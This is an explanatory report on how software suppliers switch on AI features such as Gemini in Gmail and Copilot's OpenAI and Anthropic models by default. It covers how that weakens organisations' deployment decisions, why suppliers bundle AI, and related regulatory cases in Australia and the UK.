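# AI features switched on by default, and the loss of the organisation's decision to deploy

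## What a deployment decision is and what it used to do

Software suppliers add artificial intelligence (AI) features to products that organisations already use, and often switch them on for everyone who does not object. On Tuesday 10 November 2026, Google (2026) announced two features built on its Gemini models for all adult users of Google Workspace, the email, documents and calendar package it sells to companies and schools. One puts an AI summary at the top of long email threads in Gmail. The other drafts or rewrites messages from a short prompt. Google wrote that both would be "ON by default". The rollout began the same day, and the features could take up to 15 days to appear. An office manager could read her email on Monday without AI summaries and find them there on Tuesday, though nobody at her company had asked for them, tested them or agreed to them. Regulators could target the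 supplier's choice of setting, the decision to adopt, or both.

A default is the setting that applies if nobody makes a choice. A default-on, or opt-out, feature runs unless someone switches it off, and a default-off, or opt-in, feature stays off until someone switches it on. The supplier, the company that sells the software and sets its defaults, can change a default in either direction. Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* reports that in September 2026 Microsoft changed the default for text predictions from on to off for new installations, after customers told it that they generally preferred to type their own text. A supplier can also set no default and use an active choice, which requires the user to choose yes or no before continuing.

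In an online service such as Workspace, each customer organisation has a tenant, its own account and settings within the shared service, and an administrator controls those settings for all its users. Google told administrators that they could disable the Gemini features in Gmail, but many customers have only limited control over them. *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) explains that the summaries and drafting depend on a broader setting called "smart features", which is on by default except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. An administrator can change that default, but each employee can change the setting back. Only certain business and education plans include a narrower switch for Gemini in Gmail. The notice window, the time between a feature's announcement and its automatic activation, ranged from nothing to about two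 weeks, depending on when the rollout reached an account.

### Release, integration and deployment

An AI summary appears in an office inbox after three decisions. A laboratory decides to release a model, a supplier decides to build it into a product, and an organisation decides to use that product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for policymakers, distinguishes model release from system integration. Model release gives other people access to a model, as a download or through an online interface. System integration combines one or more models with other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

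An AI function is embedded AI when the product around it also has substantial other uses. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) describes the model in such a product as one component alongside user interfaces, data pipelines and links to existing systems. Gmail, for example, was an email program for about twenty years before it summarised threads, and many customers want it only for email.

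Sources define the customer's role inconsistently. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, deployment means making an integrated system available for its intended use, so Google deployed the Gmail features. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reserves "deployer" for whoever adapts a model to a specific use, and calls the firm at the end of the chain a user. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act separates providers of models and providers of systems from deployers. Under the Act, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. An organisation makes a deployment decision, in the sense that matters for defaults, when it deliberately approves the use of an AI system for a purpose. A company whose staff use the Gmail summaries at work may well be a deployer under the Act even if nobody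 there made a deployment decision.

Default-on features weaken or remove only the customer's decision. The laboratory's release and the supplier's integration are still deliberate. Google chose to build Gemini and add it to Gmail, and it chose the date. In Gmail, the customer's decision became weaker, though an administrator who reads the announcement can still refuse. In Google Docs, it disappeared for at least one feature. Google (2025) introduced a tool that lets users ground Gemini in linked files, made it available by default, and told administrators that there was "no admin control". Employees could ignore the side panel containing the tool, but their employer could not turn the tool off.

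The customer's decision matters because of what the customer knows. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, users best understand how they will use an AI system, and so what happens if it fails, but they may not know about limitations that companies further up the chain have found, and nobody in the chain sees the whole. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a similar division of knowledge and fairly concludes that some safeguards belong with the laboratory. For example, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data works better there than in every product built on the model. But no laboratory knows which inbox at a given firm receives the bank notices. Alamo advises small businesses to list the inboxes that handle client money, health information, payroll or legal matters and to decide on each one, since a front desk that answers scheduling questions is a different case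 from a bookkeeper.

### The steps of a conventional deployment

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation first works out what a system is for and where it will operate, then makes an "initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy it. NIST advises basing that decision on an assessment of the system in its context, including its relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits.

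The Australian Government has set out a comparable decision step by step as part of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The current version of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most federal departments and agencies.

A deployment decision begins with a request. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a team that wants to use AI first describes the problem without mentioning AI. It then sets out the purpose, the expected benefits and any non-AI alternatives, which may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. For example, if an agency receives more public submissions than its staff can read closely, the problem is the backlog and the purpose is to review the submissions faster and in more depth. Someone can later judge whether the system achieves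 that purpose. The request also produces a named owner, since under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, each use of AI covered by the policy has a designated person who answers for its assessment and monitoring.

The risk and data review comes next. An assessing officer rates how likely and how serious the harm would be in eight categories, including discrimination, privacy, security and harm to people or the environment. The highest rating in any category becomes the overall rating, and an officer in doubt picks the higher one. If every risk is low, the officer can recommend skipping the full assessment. If any risk is medium or above, the officer has to complete the full assessment, narrow the use until the risks are low, or decide to "not proceed with the AI use case". An approving officer then checks the recommendation. The review produces a written risk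 assessment and gives someone with authority a chance to refuse.

Part of the review covers where data goes. Buying for Victoria's *Navigating AI procurement*, purchasing guidance from an Australian state, lists separate privacy and security assessments as possible steps. Reviewers need to identify any subprocessor, another company that handles customers' data on the supplier's behalf. An AI feature can add one, such as the laboratory whose model the supplier rents.

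The organisation then writes the answers into the contract as obligations. The Digital Transformation Agency tells buyers to establish whether the supplier will host data overseas, how it handles new versions of the model, who is liable if the product fails, what records the agency will get, and what happens to its data when the contract ends. Staff then configure the system, deciding who can use it and what it can access, and test it against criteria set in advance. They record the failures in a test report, along with whether to fix them before launch. Training comes next. The APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, lists AI training among the policy's mandatory requirements.

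By the time a system goes live, the agency has an entry for it in its register of AI uses. The entry shows what the system does, who owns it, how risky the assessors judged it and when they last updated the assessment. For high-risk uses, it also gives the date of the next review. If a caseworker finds a garbled summary in a file two years later, she can look up whom to tell and what the system was supposed to do. A default-on feature goes live without these steps, and it has a recorded purpose, an owner and an assessment only if the organisation notices the feature and goes back to create them.

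### From installed versions to continuous updates

Organisations had lost part of this control before AI features arrived. When software was installed on an organisation's own computers, the IT department managed each upgrade. It bought the new version, tried it on a few machines and checked that old files still opened, or it could keep the old version for years. With an online service, the supplier runs the software on its own servers and changes it for all its customers. A customer who dislikes a change can complain or leave, but can seldom keep the previous version.

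ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, describes the older controls as suited to systems that organisations deployed centrally and that changed slowly and visibly, whereas suppliers now update enterprise platforms continuously. This is practitioner commentary rather than measurement, but the pattern will be familiar to many users of online office suites. Organisations still decided whether to buy a platform. That decision was the review trigger, the event that starts an organisation's risk review, and later updates came in under the original approval. This was tolerable for most updates, because a minor change such as a moved button rarely alters what happens to a company's data.

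An AI feature can change much more. Kovrr's *When the AI Arrives Inside Software You Already Bought* points out that the customer negotiated its contract before the feature existed, so the contract has no terms on model training or on how long the supplier keeps prompts. The feature also inherits the permissions of its host program, which the customer may have granted years earlier for another purpose. It is unremarkable for a search box to have access to every shared folder in a firm, but an AI system that reads those folders to compose answers may reveal a forgotten salary list.

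The outputs differ too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that general-purpose AI systems still sometimes produce false statements and can give inconsistent answers to identical inputs. A broken menu is obvious to anyone who clicks on it, but a summary that omits the one email in which a client withdrew an instruction reads as smoothly as an accurate one, and the person relying on it may never open the thread. Developers also keep adjusting AI systems after release, so a test that an organisation ran in March may not describe the feature it has in September.

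Belke (2026), in *AI update*, describes the result as AI functions that arrive with regular version updates without triggering the established approval processes. Belke runs a company that sells compliance software, and so has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the Gmail rollout fits the description. It gave every Workspace customer features that Google had previously limited to consumer accounts and particular editions, and it required no new purchase. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* cover AI "added to systems that are already in use" as well as AI that an organisation develops or buys off the shelf. For suppliers who propose AI while delivering something else, the advice is to write suitable provisions into the contract, which helps a buyer who still has a contract to negotiate.

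### Bundled features, pre-installed apps and shadow AI

Bundling means selling an AI feature as part of a product or subscription, not separately. A bundled feature can be inactive, in which case the customer has acquired the AI but has yet to decide whether to use it. A single setting can determine whether the customer has to opt in or opt out, as in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents and internal websites. The setting for one of its AI agents was "NoSites", so organisations had to opt in. Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* reports that Microsoft planned to change it to "AllSites" from mid-June 2026, which would require organisations that didn't want the agent to opt out.

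Pre-installed apps are a milder intrusion. Microsoft plans to install its Copilot app automatically on many Windows computers unless an administrator opts out. This adds an icon to the Start menu, but an employee still has to open the app. The Gmail summary, by contrast, appears above a thread that the employee was going to read anyway.

Staff also bring in AI tools without permission. *AI Trust OS* (2026) defines shadow AI as AI systems that enter working use without the knowledge or formal approval of the people responsible for security, compliance or governance. The paper compares it to "shadow IT", the cloud services that employees once adopted without the IT department's knowledge. Read literally, the definition also covers default-on features, and ISACA discusses both under that name, but they need different remedies. When an employee bypasses the organisation to use an AI tool, it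 can respond with a rule, a blocked website or a better approved tool. A default-on feature is switched on by the supplier, inside a product that the organisation has approved and told its staff to use. An employee who clicks on an AI summary in the company's email has broken no rule, and blocking the product would mean blocking the email.

### How careful the old decisions were

Many past deployment decisions were cursory, so measuring the loss against the full Australian procedure would overstate it. Airia's *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF* (2026) describes a common failure: the team that built a system fills in a checkbox form, nobody who could spot the omissions reviews it, and the form is filed permanently. Airia sells software for managing AI and bases this account on experience, without data. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) provides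 more systematic evidence from the rules under which the US military buys software. It found that high-level policy contains controls for AI, but the rules do not consistently turn them into documents that a buying team must write and a reviewer must check. The analysis covered the planning rules and two invented scenarios, so it shows a gap in the written rules but not what buying teams do in practice.

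It is fairer to compare features switched on by default with a hurried form and a manager's signature. Even that process meant that somebody knew the system was coming and could have declined it.

Organisations often did not require a signature for minor features. The Digital Transformation Agency designed its policy to exclude incidental, lower-risk uses, such as off-the-shelf software with AI grammar checks and internet searches with AI functions. An agency that classed AI email drafting as one of these uses would have allowed it without an assessment, even if the supplier had left it off and an employee had asked for it. It is less clear whether the agency could properly class it that way, because the policy covers any AI designed to use personal or sensitive data, and a government inbox holds plenty of both.

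## How a supplier switches on an AI feature for existing customers

An organisation can review a new feature only if somebody there notices it. In Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and SharePoint, the person who notices is usually the administrator who reads the Message Center, a feed of notices in the service's control panel. A notice describes a change, gives its dates and sometimes sets a deadline to act. Microsoft can rewrite a notice after posting it, and the Message Center shows only the latest version, so anyone who wants the earlier wording has to look in an outside archive.

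Microsoft also sends different customers different notices. The blogger kurtsh (2026) listed four notices about a single change to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that took effect in April 2026. Business and US government customers got separate notices, and each group's notice had one version for customers with more than 2,000 users and another for those with fewer. An administrator who asks a friend at another company what is coming may get an answer that doesn't apply to their own company.

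### OpenAI becomes a subprocessor

Copilot already used OpenAI's models, but Microsoft ran them in Azure, its own cloud, and OpenAI did not receive customers' data. In the summer of 2026 Microsoft added a second arrangement, in which OpenAI runs models on its own infrastructure as a subprocessor. The prompt an employee types in Word, and any text Copilot sends with it, can now go to OpenAI.

According to *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor* (Jain, 2026), the first public step came on 23 June, when Microsoft added OpenAI to its published list of subprocessors. In a notice on 9 July, Microsoft (2026) announced the new arrangement, with GPT-5.6 as the first model on offer, and a setting to control it. The setting was off at first but would turn on automatically on 24 July for "eligible customers" unless an administrator acted. According to Topedia's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365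 Copilot and Copilot Studio*, an administrator could refuse by opening Copilot's settings, finding the page of AI providers that act as Microsoft subprocessors, and choosing "No users" for OpenAI. An administrator could also limit the models to particular people or groups.

For those 15 days, nothing was sent to OpenAI if the setting was at "No users" or had been left untouched. On 24 July the untouched setting turned on, even for any administrator who had checked it on 10 July, seen that it was disabled and reasonably assumed it would stay that way.

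Microsoft (2026) originally warned that refusing might make some Copilot features unavailable. On 14 July it revised the notice, adding that GPT-5.6 would also come through Azure, which the new setting does not affect. For the first five days, an administrator could reasonably have thought that refusing to send data to OpenAI meant going without the new model.

Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, reports that Microsoft enabled the OpenAI-run models for eligible commercial customers as of 24 July. Some customers may have been excluded, because Jain describes a second notice under which the models stayed off until an administrator opted in. Jain attributes the difference to customers' size, licences or region, but gives no source for this and writes for a company that sells a service for tracking such notices. Checking the setting itself is still sound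 advice, because another customer's notice may not apply.

Customers who did nothing accepted fewer assurances about data location and security, as well as a new company on the list. Topedia notes that OpenAI-run models fall outside Microsoft's commitments to process data within a particular country. According to Jain, they also lack several security attestations that customers may take for granted in Copilot, including HITRUST, a certification common in US health care, and the one for payment-card data. A hospital group that requires HITRUST could have broken its own rules on 24 July without anyone there doing anything.

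### The notice window and the review board

Suppose a company has a board that reviews new uses of AI and meets every 30 days, and a supplier's notice is equally likely to arrive at any point between meetings. If the notice window is shorter than the interval between meetings, the chance that the board meets within the window is the window's length divided by that interval. For OpenAI in Copilot, the window is 15 days, so the chance is 15/30, or 50%.

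The chance is often lower in practice, because board members need papers before they meet. If they want them a week in advance, only a meeting in the last eight days of the window is useful, and a monthly board's chance falls to 8/30, or about 27%. A board that meets every 90 days has a 17% chance even if it needs no papers. With a 30-day window, a monthly board is certain to meet in time, but if members need papers a week ahead, the chance of a useful meeting falls to 77%.

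These figures describe the board, but the administrator can choose "No users" on the first day and switch the models on later if the board approves. This is probably the best response to a short window. It takes only a few clicks to make the feature off by default, but the administrator has to recognise that a routine-looking notice raises a question for the board.

An organisation that watched the subprocessor list had more notice. According to PPC Land (2026), Microsoft listed OpenAI 31 days before the switch, and its standard data contract has required 30 days' notice for new AI subprocessors since May 2026. But in the list's February 2025 edition, Microsoft (2025) promised automatic notifications of changes only to Microsoft 365 administrators in the European Economic Area (EEA) and the UK. Administrators elsewhere had to sign up for them.

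Suppliers may also change the date of a rollout. Microsoft (2025) first announced the automatic installation of the Copilot app in September 2025, then revised the notice five times. By June 2026 it said it would "resume" the installations, which implies that it had stopped them. Collab365's *Microsoft resumes automatic Copilot app installs on Windows devices* (2026) reports that the revision of 4 June gave that same day as the starting date. On 15 June Microsoft changed the start to the middle of that month. Administrators therefore got almost no warning of the restart, although they had known about the plan for nine months.

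### What happens to an earlier refusal

Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to Copilot in two stages. At first, administrators could opt in to Claude under Anthropic's own commercial terms. Anthropic then became a subprocessor under Microsoft's terms, and Microsoft replaced the old switch with a new one. The new switch appeared on 8 December 2025 and took effect on 7 January 2026. It was on by default for most commercial customers outside the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association. Where it was on by default, an organisation that had already decided against Claude and left the old switch off had to turn the new one off as well.

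Microsoft did not carry over customers' earlier choices, whether they had opted in or out, so European customers who had already opted in had to do so again. There is a fair case for asking again, since the contract had changed. But Microsoft treated silence as consent in the United States and as refusal in Europe.

In January, an organisation could refuse Anthropic's models and lose little. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent advisory firm, wrote that month that Claude was optional in Copilot's features and that an organisation without it would lose only Anthropic's agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, for which Microsoft had no equivalent. Microsoft now also uses Anthropic's models in Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams and other programs. An organisation that refused because it would lose so little may now be denying its staff a product they want.

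Microsoft used an unusual opt-out procedure in Fabric, its data analysis platform. Microsoft's *Tenant setting update* (2026) concerns a setting that lets customers assign blocks of computing capacity to Copilot. The setting was off for many customers, and Microsoft gave 30 days' notice that it would turn on from 12 February. An administrator who wanted to keep it off had to turn it on and then immediately off again. This was the only way to refuse, but Microsoft explained that it "signals that your organization plans to enable Copilot capacities later". The change had little effect, because it left existing capacities as they were.

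This procedure is probably necessary because software often stores a value for a setting only once somebody has chosen one. Until then, the setting follows the supplier's default. The screen can show the same "off" whether an administrator chose it or nobody has touched the setting.

Topedia's advice on the SharePoint agent is based on the same distinction. Microsoft's *Copilot in SharePoint will start rolling out to all tenants* (2026) dates from 15 May, about a month before the switch to opt-out. Microsoft said that existing refusals should remain in force after the switch. Topedia still recommends that administrators who have never changed the setting run the command that sets it to "NoSites", even though that is already its value, and check it again once the rollout begins.

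Sometimes the supplier removes the setting that a customer used to refuse the feature. Administrators of Viva Glint, Microsoft's employee survey tool, could turn Copilot on or off for each survey programme and each role. Microsoft (2026) announced in January that it would remove those settings in March and turn Copilot on by default for every Glint customer. The one remaining control was in a different part of Microsoft's system, and Glint administrators did not necessarily have access to it. An organisation that had switched Copilot off only inside Glint would therefore get it unless a more senior administrator refused again. Microsoft presented the change as a simplification, and one control is easier to manage than two, but the remaining control is less precise. It works by user and group, so a company could no longer allow Copilot on a canteen survey while blocking it on one about harassment.

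A supplier can also keep a setting but reduce what it controls. Microsoft had a setting that determined whether Copilot Chat appeared prominently for employees, but from late January 2026 it stopped applying inside the Copilot app (Microsoft, 2025). If administrators had kept Chat out of view there, employees without a paid Copilot licence would now see it as the app's opening page. Where administrators had blocked Chat altogether, employees could see it in the menu but still could not use it.

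### Regional defaults

Europe is the main exception in these rollouts. Microsoft excluded the EEA from the automatic installation of the Copilot app and left Anthropic's models off in the EU, EFTA and the UK. It says it left them off because they fall outside the EU Data Boundary, its commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. OpenAI-run models are inside the boundary, with some exceptions, so European customers did not have that protection in July. US government customers have no Anthropic switch because the models lack the necessary federal security authorisation.

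The European exception for Anthropic was also narrower than it looked. cloudscout.one's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026) reports that Microsoft told customers on 3 April 2026 about a separate setting for Claude in Office programs. The setting would be on from 4 May for customers whose main Anthropic setting was off, and it would send data outside the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft confirms on its page about the setting that it covers Excel and PowerPoint in the EU, EFTA and the UK, and that it is on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026, while customers with older tenants have to look up their own notice.

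According to the April notice, Word would be added to the new setting in the summer. But on 30 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that Claude would come to Word in May and would be off by default in Europe. Both statements can be true if they refer to different settings, but a European administrator who read only one of them would have the wrong idea about either Word or Excel.

The "flex routing" setting changed only where the AI runs. It lets Microsoft process European customers' requests in the United States, Canada or Australia when Copilot is busy, unless an administrator forbids it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) reported that flex routing would be on by default for existing European customers from 17 April, and argued that customers could no longer assume Microsoft would leave features with data-residency implications off. A reader with a Dutch tenant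 then quoted a different notice, in which flex routing was off. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* suggests that it may have been off by default for large businesses, schools and public bodies. If so, it was on by default for smaller customers, which are the least likely to employ a data-protection specialist who could assess it.

### Google's rollout compared

Google gave less warning of its November 2026 Gmail rollout than Microsoft did of its own, and a board that meets monthly had at best an even chance of meeting before the features arrived. Google's regional exception was wider than Microsoft's in that it included Japan. Switching off "smart features" in Gmail was a weaker refusal than choosing "No users" in Copilot, because an employee cannot overrule the Copilot setting.

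The table sets the main rollouts side by side.

| Change | Notice window | Who can refuse | Regional exceptions | Lost by refusing | Is an earlier refusal kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-run models in Copilot, July 2026 | 15 days | Administrator | Not offered in government or sovereign clouds | Some Copilot features | Only if the administrator chose "No users" |
| Anthropic models in Copilot, January 2026 | 30 days | Global administrator | Off in the EU, EFTA and UK; absent from government clouds | Anthropic's Office agents and, later, other features | No, if the old opt-in switch was simply left off |
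| Anthropic models in Excel and PowerPoint, May 2026 | 31 days | Administrator | Applies only in the EU, EFTA and UK | Claude in those programs | No, a refusal in the main Anthropic setting does not cover it |
| Copilot in SharePoint, June 2026 | About a month | SharePoint administrator | EU and UK customers must first allow Anthropic's model | The Copilot button and chat in SharePoint | Yes, according to Microsoft |
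| Copilot in Viva Glint, March 2026 | About five weeks | Senior administrators only | None announced | Copilot in Glint | No, if made with the switches that Microsoft removed |
| Copilot app on Windows, June 2026 restart | Almost none | Administrator | EEA excluded | Automatic installation of the app | Not stated |
| Gemini in Gmail, November 2026 | None to about two weeks | Administrator, or each employee | "Smart features" off in the EEA, UK, Switzerland and Japan | All "smart features", on plans without a narrower switch | Employees can reverse an administrator's default |

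### A new model behind an old feature

An employee who used Copilot in Word on 23 July and again on 25 July saw the same button and text box, but a different company could have processed her text the second time. Berry found it unclear how Copilot's menu would distinguish models run by OpenAI from those run by Microsoft. In a June update, Directions on Microsoft (2026) made the same complaint about Claude, noting that users cannot always tell which model a feature uses. Microsoft does provide some labels, and its page on Anthropic mentions indicators that show when Claude is in use.

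One request can also involve several models. Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes reports, can draft a report with one model and then use another to make it more complete and better structured. An organisation that has tested only the first model therefore knows only part of what it needs to about the report.

Even a customer that opted in to an AI feature can end up with a version it did not choose. In early 2026 some organisations had joined a preview of the SharePoint agent. In March Microsoft replaced the preview's model with a more capable one from Anthropic, which could plan and carry out tasks across a site. EU and UK customers had to act before they could use the new version, according to a notice that PUPUWEB (2026) reposted. Customers elsewhere who already had Anthropic switched on received it automatically, according to a parallel notice that PUPUWEB (2026) summarised.

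Refusing a subprocessor does not let a customer keep the model it tested either, because the setting controls only which company processes the data. An administrator who chose "No users" in July kept prompts off OpenAI's servers, but GPT-5.6 could still reach the customer's staff through Azure.

Microsoft left at least one model, Claude Fable 5, off by default everywhere when it added it to a preview of Copilot Cowork in June 2026. itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)* reproduces the explanation that Anthropic retains data from this model and supplies the model under its own terms. Earlier Claude models were also opt-in under Anthropic's terms, then on by default outside Europe once Microsoft's contract covered them. Microsoft appears to choose its defaults largely according to who holds the data and under which contract, and much less according to what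 the model can do or what a particular customer will use it for.

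## Why suppliers bundle AI and switch it on

Bundling an AI feature and switching it on are separate choices, and suppliers have different reasons for each. Bundling can let a supplier charge more for a subscription even if nobody uses the AI in it. Switching the feature on gets people to use it, which costs the supplier money, because a model has to run every time Gmail summarises a thread.

### Why a bundle can earn more than separate sale

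Suppose a supplier sells an office package and an AI assistant to two customers with the same number of staff. It must offer both the same prices, and we assume for now that the assistant costs nothing to run. The table shows the most each customer would pay per user per month.

| Customer | Office package | AI assistant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy firm | $12 | $2 | $14 |
| Marketing agency | $8 | $6 | $14 |

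If the supplier sells the products separately, its best prices are $8 for the package, which both customers pay, and $6 for the assistant, which only the agency pays. It earns $22 in total. If it sells only the bundle, it can charge each customer $14 and earn $28. The accountants then pay $14 instead of $8 and get an assistant worth $2 to them.

The economist George Stigler used this reasoning in 1963 to explain why distributors sold films in blocks. Bundling earns more when customers differ more in what they would pay for each part than in what they would pay for the whole. If the accountants valued the assistant at $6 and the agency valued it at $2, the bundle would earn at most $20, while selling the products separately would still earn $22.

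Bundling still earns more in this example when running costs are included. If the assistant costs $3 per user to run, selling it separately earns $19 and bundling it earns $22, although the bundle gives the accountants something that costs more to run than it is worth to them. If they never open it, the supplier also avoids their $3 running cost.

An off switch can also help the supplier. Suppose the accountants dislike the assistant enough that including it lowers the value of the package to them by $3. Without an off switch, they would pay only $9 for the bundle, and the supplier would do better to sell the products separately. If they can switch the assistant off, they will pay up to $12. The supplier can then charge both customers $12 and earn $24, with the accountants paying the full bundle price even when the assistant is off.

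When a supplier sells an AI assistant separately, each customer has to decide whether to buy it. At an agency, someone has to ask for the assistant and someone has to approve the cost, while an accounting firm might look at the price and decline. When the assistant is bundled, both firms just renew their office package. The accounting firm can't refuse to pay for the assistant without giving up its email, and nobody at either firm has to ask what the assistant is for.

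### Gemini in Workspace

In January 2025, Google stopped selling Gemini as an add-on to Workspace's Business Standard plan, included it in the plan and raised the plan's price from $12 to $14 per user per month. The add-on had cost $20 per user per month, so the price per user fell from $32 to $14 for customers who had bought it and rose by about 17% for everyone else.

Before Google included Gemini in the plan, a firm with 50 employees would have had to spend $12,000 a year on add-ons to give it to all of them, and a manager would probably have asked for a justification. Afterwards, the firm's bill rose by $1,200 a year, with Gemini included for everyone. Google lost the $20 a month it had charged for each add-on but gained $2 a month from every user on the plan. Ignoring running costs, Google made more money from that plan if fewer than one in ten users had bought the add-on.

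### Copilot in Microsoft's home subscriptions

Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions in Australia on 31 October 2024, and worldwide the following January. *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, a notice from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, lists annual price increases from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Microsoft wrote that the increase reflected "the value we've added over the past decade" and would help pay for further innovation.

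The ACCC sued Microsoft in the Federal Court on 27 October 2025. It alleges that two emails and a blog post gave about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal a false choice between accepting Copilot at the higher price and cancelling. A third option, the "Classic" plan, kept the old features and the old price without Copilot, but subscribers could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The regulator alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plans deliberately to keep more people on the expensive ones.

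The example of the two firms shows why a supplier might not tell customers about the cheaper plan. If it sells the bundle at $14 but openly offers the old package at $8, the accountants choose the old package and the supplier earns $22, the same as from separate sale. If the accountants don't know about the old package, they buy the bundle and the supplier earns $6 more. In Australia the price difference was A$40 or A$50 per subscription. If all 2.7 million subscribers paid it for one year, the total would be between A$108 million and A$135 million, though some of them presumably wanted Copilot.

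In November 2025 Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers, conceded it could have been clearer about the Classic plans, and offered refunds to people who moved to one. The ACCC is also seeking penalties. Each breach can carry a penalty of up to A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court can't work out the benefit, the limit can rise to 30% of Microsoft's adjusted turnover over the period of the breach. The ACCC published its notice at the start of the case, before any ruling, so its account of Microsoft's motives is an allegation.

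The dispute reached the UK, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, opened an investigation on 27 July 2026 into whether Microsoft gave home subscribers clear information about their options before renewal. The CMA says on its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), that it has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year.

### What suppliers gain when people use the feature

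Suppliers switch AI features on partly to help secure the next renewal, even though a customer who pays for AI and ignores it is cheaper to serve. Customers whose staff read the assistant's summaries every morning are less likely to ask why the price went up than customers who have never seen it.

Investors also want evidence that people use AI. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3% of the roughly 450 million paid seats for business versions of Microsoft 365. *Pension fund sues Microsoft, says it misled investors over Copilot AI* (Romero, 2026) reports that a police and fire pension fund sued the company and four of its executives on 12 June. The complaint accuses Microsoft of misleading investors with overly optimistic claims about Copilot, according to *Shareholders say Microsoft's AI story doesn't match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026).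 Switching a feature on by default can't directly increase the number of paid seats, but it can increase the number of active users, especially if the supplier counts anyone who sees a summary. This gives suppliers an incentive to switch features on, though the lawsuit isn't evidence that Microsoft did so for that reason.

Use also produces data that a supplier can learn from, such as which summaries people open and which drafts they delete, even if it never trains a model on what they wrote. Startup Daily's *ACCC sues Microsoft, alleging it misled 2.7 million Australians* notes that Microsoft says it does not use customers' content and prompts to train Copilot. That promise is valuable to customers, but it does not rule out learning from records of use.

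The last commercial reason is to keep out rivals. In *Anonymous provider of AI services* (2026), a competitor complained to the CMA that Microsoft steers customers towards its own AI, citing the free Copilot Chat that comes with many Microsoft licences. A rival has to persuade an organisation to pay for a second assistant when the first is already in its email. The competitor would gain if the CMA acted, but the CMA had already raised a similar concern itself. *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026), the CMA's invitation to comment published in May, suggested that defaults and "pre-enabled functionality" may influence what customers choose. It added that features which learn from use become more valuable the longer people use them, which could strengthen the effect of a default.

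### The reasons suppliers give

Suppliers say that people can't benefit from a feature they never find. Microsoft gave easier discovery as a reason for installing the Copilot app automatically. The argument has some merit, because office programs contain hundreds of functions and few employees search the menus. Someone who would save half an hour a day with AI summaries may never learn that they exist if an administrator has to enable them first.

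Another argument for bundling is equal access. When Gemini cost $20 per user, a company might have bought it for its managers but not for the receptionist, who probably handles more routine email than they do. Including it in the plan gave it to both. It also helped small firms, which are less likely to have someone to compare AI products. In the two-firm example, the accountants get an assistant they value at $2 but would never have bought at $6. If it costs less than $2 to run, there is a net gain, although the supplier captures it through the price.

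Bundling also simplifies administration. If every customer has the same features, the supplier can write one set of instructions, and its support staff don't have to work out which add-ons a caller has bought. The customer's administrator doesn't have to assign licences one by one or explain why some staff have features that others lack. The CMA accepts that bundles can offer convenience and discounts, and that close integration can improve security and performance.

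For many employers, the strongest argument for a built-in assistant is that it gives staff an alternative to personal AI accounts. Staff who have no AI at work may paste a client's letter into a free chatbot at home or on their phone, where the employer has no contract with the supplier and no record of the exchange. The company's contract covers an assistant inside its own software, and the administrator can control who uses it. Microsoft promotes Copilot Chat to businesses partly on these grounds. An employer that switches off the built-in assistant and offers nothing else may well end up with more shadow AI.

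These are better arguments for including AI in a product than for switching it on without asking. An administrator who was asked to choose would discover the feature just as easily, and the company's controls would apply equally well if she switched it on. The supplier's case for default-on is strongest where nobody would make the choice, as in a small firm with no IT staff, but that firm is also the least likely to notice if the feature is unsuitable.

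### Competition inquiries into AI bundling

The UK has the most developed inquiry. On 14 May 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software, a legal designation for firms with substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA estimates that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on Microsoft's business software for work. The investigation covers Copilot features in Outlook, Word and Excel as well as the surrounding software.

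The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, proposed to designate Microsoft. The CMA released the responses on 2 December and must make a final decision by 13 February 2027. Designation would allow the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules on how the company behaves, but would not itself change any setting. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that before acting the CMA plans to look further at whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether rivals can compete with Copilot on equal terms. According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), the CMA's plans also include possible further work on AI features.

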